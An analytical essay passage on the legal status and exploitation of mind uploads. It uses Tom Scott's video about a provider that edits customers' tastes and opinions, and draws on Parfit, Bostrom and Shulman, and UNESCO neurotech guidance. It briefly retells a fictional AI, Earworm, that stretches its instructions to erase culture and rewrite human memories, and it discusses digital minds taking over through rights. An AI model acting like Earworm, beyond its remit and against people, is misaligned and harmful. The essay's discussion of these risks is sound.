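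A customer might be able to consent in advance to having their preferences changed. People already take drugs to reduce a craving for alcohol because they don't trust what they will want later. If a customer agreed to prefer one brand of cola for a year in return for a lower bill, it would be hard to say that anyone had wronged them, as long as they had a decent alternative and could change back.

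Scott's clause is much broader. It covers whichever products future sponsors want to sell, so the customer can't know what they are agreeing to like. They may also lose the ability to withdraw, because once edited they may see no reason to, and the provider profits if they stay. Their later approval is therefore poor evidence of consent. The provider could check better by restoring the customer's old tastes once a year and asking again, though it would probably lose some sponsors by doing so.

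### Running slowly and losing a faculty

Throttling an upload could mean that the provider runs the whole mind more slowly, or that it keeps the speed the same and switches parts of the mind off.

If an upload runs at a fraction s of normal speed for T outside years, it lives through s × T years. At quarter speed, it lives through 10 years while 40 pass outside. Those 10 years may feel normal, because the upload's thoughts and simulated surroundings slow down together, but the difference would show up in dealings with the living. A daughter who was 30 at the start would be 70 by the end, and on the phone she would seem to talk four times too fast.

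How much life the upload loses by running slowly depends on whether the contract limits computing or calendar time. If the customer has paid for ten years of computing at full speed, quarter speed spreads the same ten lived years over 40 calendar years. They fall behind their family but lose no life. If the contract instead ends on a date 40 years away, they lose 30 lived years by running at quarter speed.

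Switching off creativity or self-awareness changes the person, while slowing a mind down reduces how much time they experience. A composer run at quarter speed still writes music, only more slowly, but a composer without creativity can't write any even at full speed. Losing subconscious thought might be worse. People find words and recognise faces without conscious effort, so a customer without subconscious thought might not be able to finish a sentence.

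The provider could point out that people lose self-awareness every night and don't complain. A short interruption may do little harm. But a throttled customer might go on talking to their family and buying things, which sleepers don't usually do. If the customer said they felt fine, that would be weak evidence that nothing was wrong. Some people with a paralysed arm after a stroke insist that the arm is fine, because the stroke has also damaged their ability to notice the problem.

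The provider saves money on machines, and customers on the higher tiers keep full service at busy times. But it isn't clear that switching off self-awareness in particular would save anything, since nobody knows whether it is a separate process.

### Thoughts that conflict with a ruling

In 1952 a British court convicted the mathematician Alan Turing of gross indecency for a relationship with another man. He accepted hormone treatment instead of prison. The treatment changed his body, but he still thought he had done nothing wrong. Parliament partly repealed the law in 1967, and the Queen pardoned him in 2013.

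Scott's provider would have changed Turing's opinion too. Its customers can no longer think that a court is wrong. This also harms everyone else, because bad rulings get overturned when people keep disagreeing with them. An upload who thought in November 2025 that Getty should have won would have contradicted a ruling. A month later, the High Court gave Getty permission to argue that. If Getty succeeds, the provider would have to restore the upload's original opinion.

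The case for editing someone dangerous is stronger. A person with a violent compulsion might prefer losing it to decades of confinement, and for an upload this could well be the more humane choice. But a court would decide that after hearing evidence about the person's conduct. In the video, the provider interprets the rulings itself and applies them to its customers' thoughts, whatever they have done. It would probably remove too much, because somebody might sue over an opinion that remains, while a customer who no longer holds an opinion won't sue to get it back.

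This gives the provider some legal safety but gives the winner of the original case almost nothing, since a ruling only requires the other side to obey it, not to agree with it.

### Many small edits

If the upload is the person who died, which many philosophers dispute, would it still be the same person after years of edits?

Parfit's account is useful to try because it depends on psychology, not on having the same body. Two people at different times are psychologically connected if, for example, the later one remembers what the earlier one did, or has the same beliefs and desires. They are strongly connected if they have at least half as many of these links as nearly everyone has from one day to the next. Psychological continuity is an overlapping chain of strong connections. An old man may remember nothing of being five, but each day of his life connects strongly to the one before. On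 this account he is the same person as the boy, so long as nobody else is continuous with the boy.

Suppose that each month the provider removes 1 percent of whatever remains of the customer's original memories, tastes and opinions, and nothing else changes. After n months, 0.99ⁿ of the original is left, which is about 30 percent after ten years and 9 percent after twenty. Each edit is far too small to break the chain, so the customer is still the same person after twenty years.

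Parfit thought this answer mattered less than people suppose. He also cared about psychological connectedness, which comes in degrees, and little of it would remain after twenty years. Someone facing these edits could reasonably fear them almost as much as deletion, even though they wouldn't die on any particular day.

Ordinary people also lose much of what they were at twenty by the time they are sixty, and we don't usually mourn them. But they change largely through their own choices and experiences, whereas sponsors and lawyers decide what happens to Scott's customer. Counting the surviving connections doesn't capture this difference, which is a weakness in using Parfit's account here. The account does show why judging the provider's edits one at a time would be a mistake, since each could pass as minor even if together they removed nine-tenths of the customer.

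## Who controls an upload, and what could limit that control

No landlord, employer or hospital can take away nine-tenths of someone's mind over twenty years and charge them for it. Scott's provider could, and the video relies on an unspoken argument about why:

1. An upload exists only while a provider runs it.
2. The provider can also copy the upload, edit it and set its price.
3. The law treats the upload as data or as a customer, not as a person.
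4. So the provider has a power over the upload that no landlord, employer or hospital has over anyone.

### Dependence and copying

An upload needs a computer, but it may not need this provider's. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, a list of tentative claims about how people and digital minds might live together, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) propose that a mind could survive a move from one machine to another. If so, the customer depends on this company mainly because it has the file and won't hand it over.

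Like an upload, a patient on a ventilator depends on a machine. The patient dies if the hospital turns it off, and the hospital can also sedate them. But the law counts the patient as a person, relatives visit, and a nurse would notice if something were wrong. An upload has only the visitors its provider lets in. Bostrom and Shulman point out that someone could imprison or mistreat a digital mind invisibly, inside a computer.

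Copying lets the provider repeat its pitch until the customer agrees, which no hospital can do with a patient. If the customer refuses the contract, the provider can delete them, as it said it would, then load the same scan again and try a friendlier voice. The new customer remembers nothing of the first attempt. If each version of the pitch independently had only a 1 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one yes in 300 attempts would be 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 percent. Bostrom and Shulman warn more generally that experiments on exact copies could reveal a mind's weaknesses, which an attacker could then use against every copy.

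Encryption might offer some protection. Cryptographers know how to compute on encrypted data without decrypting it, so a provider could in principle run a mind that it cannot read. The provider would then find it very hard to edit a particular memory or taste. But the known methods slow computation enormously, and the provider could still turn the machine off.

### Customer, data or person

A legal person needn't be human, since companies count too, as a Local News Matters article about AI explains. But a human's legal personhood normally ends at death, as the Thai civil code explicitly states. Under that rule, Scott's customer stopped being a legal person in 2052, and their money went to their heirs.

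The video doesn't quite fit this. Its customer has money to spend, and the provider asks for their agreement, so the customer can apparently own property and make contracts, two of the main things legal persons do. A company that regarded them purely as data would have no reason to ask. Scott's provider seems to treat the customer as a person when it needs their agreement and as a file afterwards. A court ought to reject that, because anyone who can be bound by a contract is also enough of a person to sue over it.

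The series *Upload* is harsher and more consistent. In JURIST's *Law, Artificial Intelligence, And Science Fiction*, Marinotti and Lubin argue that existing copyright and contract law could produce its world without anyone intending it. The US Copyright Office registers only works created by a human being. In 2020 a court in Shenzhen did protect stories written by an AI called Dreamwriter, but it gave the rights to Tencent, which made the AI. The residents of the series' afterlife invent pranks, write prose and play cinematic golf shots, but their provider, Horizen, owns all of it, so they cannot use their work to buy their way out.

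Contract law doesn't help uploads much. Marinotti and Lubin think a court that doesn't recognise uploads as persons won't count their mistreatment as unconscionable, however one-sided the terms are. Uploads also have no remedy if Horizen breaks its own terms. Since the living pay the bills, they are Horizen's customers and the upload is the product. Scott's upload is both customer and product, since they pay for tier three and the provider also sells their preferences to sponsors.

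People generally can't sign away their legal personhood, just as they can't sell themselves into slavery, so the weak point in this analysis is its suggestion that Nathan did so by accepting Horizen's terms. Horizen's clause would be void if the law recognised uploads as persons, and unnecessary if it didn't. The imbalance therefore exists mostly because the law doesn't address uploads, and legislators could change that without renegotiating any contracts.

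### When nothing has gone wrong

Scott made two more shorts about copied and edited minds, which the episode database TheTVDB dates to December 2018. In the later one, the host of a prank channel takes revenge for a fairly mild prank by stealing his roommate's expensive brain backup and running it in a simulated world. According to TV Tropes, he traps the copy with its worst fears and makes it unable to breathe, and he finds this hilarious. He then releases the backup so that his followers can torment it too.

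If the law treated the backup as data, the prankster would be guilty of something like theft, and the roommate, not the copy, would be the only victim. Bostrom and Shulman say that pirating a digital mind can be tantamount to kidnapping, which is closer to what is wrong here. A provider with better security might have stopped the prankster, so a provider's control over its files can protect uploads as well as threaten them.

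"The Artificial Intelligence That Deleted A Century" is about an accident. Engineers build an experimental system called Earworm to remove copyrighted videos from a website, and leave it running over Christmas. It becomes far more intelligent than they thought possible and interprets "our system" in its instructions as the whole world. It erases almost all modern culture, including people's memories of it, and rewrites their minds so that this seems normal. Humanity probably survives only because the engineers had also told Earworm to minimise disruption. A clearer instruction, or somebody in the office over Christmas, might have prevented the accident.

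Neither would help the customer in "Welcome to Life". That system also deletes songs and calms people down, but it does so because its operator wants it to, so an engineer who inspected it would find it working as intended. The system harms the customer because it serves the provider, its sponsors and copyright owners. Fixing this means restricting what the provider may do, or giving the customer some power against it.

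### Rights for digital people

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, make a case for giving digital people the rights to hold property, make contracts and sue humans who harm them. They write mainly about AI systems, but the same rights would suit uploads. They say that without new laws, digital people will have no legal protection.

Property rights would let Scott's customer keep their estate. The right to make contracts is less clearly helpful, because a court could then enforce the contract that traps them. The right to sue would be more useful, but the customer would need to reach a lawyer from inside the provider's machines, and the provider could remove their wish to complain.

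MacAskill and Moorhouse also suggest a right to leave certain conditions permanently and a ban on reloading copies that objected to it. Under these rules, if a customer refused the contract, the provider couldn't keep restarting them until some version agreed, but the customer would still have nowhere else to go.

They also suggest banning the simulation of any living person without consent. This might protect the roommate in the prank video, who presumably agreed to a backup but not to anyone running it. As worded, the ban wouldn't cover Scott's customer, who is dead. Extending it to the dead would be easy enough, and people could record their wishes in a will.

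Giving digital minds as many rights as possible could be risky, because some rights would give them legitimate power that makes it easier to take over, suddenly or gradually. Voting is the clearest case, since if every running copy had a vote, whoever copied themselves fastest could win the election. But rights could also make a takeover less likely, because a digital mind that can earn money and go to court has less reason to use force.

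The warning matters less for uploads than for AI systems. An uploaded accountant on tier three who wins control of their own savings is no danger to anybody. A million copies of the accountant might be, but a rule about copying and voting would deal with that risk, which is no reason to refuse property rights to a single upload.

Bostrom and Shulman are warier of relying on consent. They think that even a digital mind as capable as a human adult may need protection beyond informed consent, especially where somebody has engineered the consent. They also worry that one unusually compliant individual could copy itself into an enormous exploited underclass. One of their safeguards would let an earlier saved state of a mind observe the effects of an edit and approve or veto it. A saved version of the customer from before the sponsor's edit could then see that it had made them a cola enthusiast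 and decide whether to keep the change. This is a much better check than asking the edited customer, but the earlier self would be conscious too, and somebody would have to decide what happened to them afterward.

*Comment on "Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society"* criticizes their list as too conservative and too anthropomorphic, as though it were adapted from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. That criticism may be fair for AIs that are nothing like people, but it has much less force for uploads, who were human beings until recently and would probably welcome the rights in the Universal Declaration.

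### Moving to another provider

If customers could leave, providers would have to compete for them. Suppose a rival offers the same service for $30,000 a year, and moving costs $20,000 once. Ignoring interest, a customer who expects to last another ten years saves money by moving if their present provider charges more than $32,000 a year. For one who expects to last a century, the threshold is $30,200. Uploads should therefore be unusually willing to switch, and competition could keep prices lower than it does for phone contracts. But a customer who can't raise $20,000 can't leave, however much the provider charges, and if nobody can leave, the provider can charge customers everything they have.

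For a customer to have a real right to switch providers, the old provider would have to delete its copy, or it would still control one version of them. The two companies would need compatible systems. The customer would also need a private way to contact the new provider, and protection against edits that made them more loyal to the old one. European data law lets people take some of their data to a competitor, but it does not cover the dead. Moving files would also give thieves more chances to steal them, as the prank video suggests.

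Customers may stay even when they are free to leave. EFF, an American digital rights group, says people who make online videos largely depend on one platform to reach an audience. An upload whose late husband and friends all live on one provider's network would have a stronger reason to put up with that provider's terms.

Competition might work better before death, when people can compare companies and nobody can edit their opinions. Even then they would have trouble judging quality, because the best-informed reviewers would be existing uploads, and a provider could make all of them rate it highly. Competition would also do little about the fee for songs if rights holders threatened to sue every provider.

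### Trustees and inspectors

A person could leave money in a trust, which a trustee manages for somebody else's benefit. The trustee could pay the provider one year at a time, insist on talking to the upload in private, and move the upload to another provider if the service got worse. A trustee who used the account to get their own way, as Nathan's girlfriend does in *Upload*, would be in breach of trust.

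Such a trust might be possible before uploads become legal persons. American states let people leave money in trust for the care of a pet, and a court can appoint somebody to enforce it. Being treated legally like a pet would be slightly humiliating for an upload, but better than being treated as a file. Money is the larger problem, because a trustee with a small fund has little bargaining power. Thousands of tier-three customers might do better with one trustee who could threaten to move them all at once.

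The trustee would still need to know what was happening on the provider's machines. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that a digital mind could inspect private hardware with full access, report any crime, and then discard its memories of everything else. Its code could be public so that everyone could check how it worked. This could protect privacy, and it might have saved the roommate's copy. In Scott's video, however, the company is following its contract, so the inspector would have nothing to report unless lawmakers had first made the provider's edits illegal.

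### Would the UNESCO recommendation apply?

In November 2025 the member states of UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology. UN News (2025) describes it as non-binding guidance for national policies. A UNESCO summary defines neurotechnologies as devices, systems and procedures that interact with the human nervous system. The summary's examples include headbands that measure brain activity and implants that treat Parkinson's disease, but it doesn't mention uploads.

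Scanning a brain would probably count. Running the upload afterwards is less certain to, because an upload has only a model of a nervous system. A lawyer could argue that the file is neural data, which, according to the summary, reveals information about the structure, activity and function of the nervous system. Under the recommendation, governments should protect such data, for instance by requiring explicit opt-in or another legal basis before anybody collects, modifies or shares it. This might restrict the provider's edits, but only by treating the upload as a record of a dead person's brain.

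If the recommendation did apply, the provider's practices would conflict with it. Inside Privacy's *UNESCO adopts first global framework on neurotechnology ethics* reports that it calls for limits on using neural data to nudge people, and for a ban on using neurotechnology to market to them in their sleep. Governments that support these rules would presumably object to a sponsor rewriting someone's tastes. The May 2025 draft, quoted in The Sociable's *UN finalizes neurotech ethics draft, to be adopted at General Conference* (2025), also gave people the right to stop using neurotechnology at any time. For an upload, stopping means death, so this right would offer them the same choice as Scott's provider does.

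Non-binding texts can still influence law. Inside Privacy notes that UNESCO's earlier recommendation on AI partly inspired the European Union's AI Act. But someone would have to deliberately add uploads to such rules.

### Objections to the argument

A society that could upload people might already have given uploads rights. The voters who might demand a copyright exception for their dead relatives would presumably want other rights for them too, and would expect to become uploads themselves. The living also don't know which tier they will be able to afford, so they have a selfish reason to make the lowest one bearable.

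But they may notice the problem late. Marinotti and Lubin observe that the activists in *Upload* campaign for everyone's right to enter Horizen's afterlife, not for the rights of the people already inside. They take this as a warning against embracing new digital rights before asking what those rights would lead to. Providers could also influence the debate. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI developers to face pressure to shape their systems' stated beliefs in convenient ways, for example by training them to prefer servitude or to deny being sentient. A provider could do the same to uploads, and the public would then hear only from uploads who say they are satisfied. Uploads would probably gain rights eventually, but perhaps too late for the first generation.

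Scott's video is a comedy, not evidence of what will happen. He chose every clause in the contract, and he could as easily have written about a charity that runs uploads of the dead at cost and never touches their memories. That video would have been less funny, and fewer people would have shared it, which is a reason to distrust the impression that vivid stories leave about the future. The story is more useful as a test case, because anyone can ask which existing law would forbid a given clause, and the answer doesn't depend on how likely the story is.

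The argument also assumes that uploads are conscious. The philosopher John Searle denied that simulating a brain would produce a mind, just as simulating a storm doesn't get anyone wet. Bostrom and Shulman think a sufficiently accurate copy of a brain would be conscious, though in their list they mostly state this and leave the arguments to other works. If Searle was right, the provider's edits don't harm the uploads, and the people the provider has wronged are the families paying to talk to a program. Nobody knows who is right. Someone who thought there was a one in ten chance that uploads are conscious should still want to ban torturing them for fun, since the ban would require giving up almost nothing, but might reasonably hesitate to guarantee every upload free computing for ever.

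An upload could also be conscious without being the person who died. Bostrom and Shulman compare uploading to waking from a coma, while many philosophers think the original person is dead and the upload is somebody new. If they are right, the provider would still be at fault for creating a person with false memories of a whole life and demanding payment from them within minutes. The new person would owe nothing under any contract the dead person had signed. They might also have no right to the dead person's money, and so no way to pay for even tier three.
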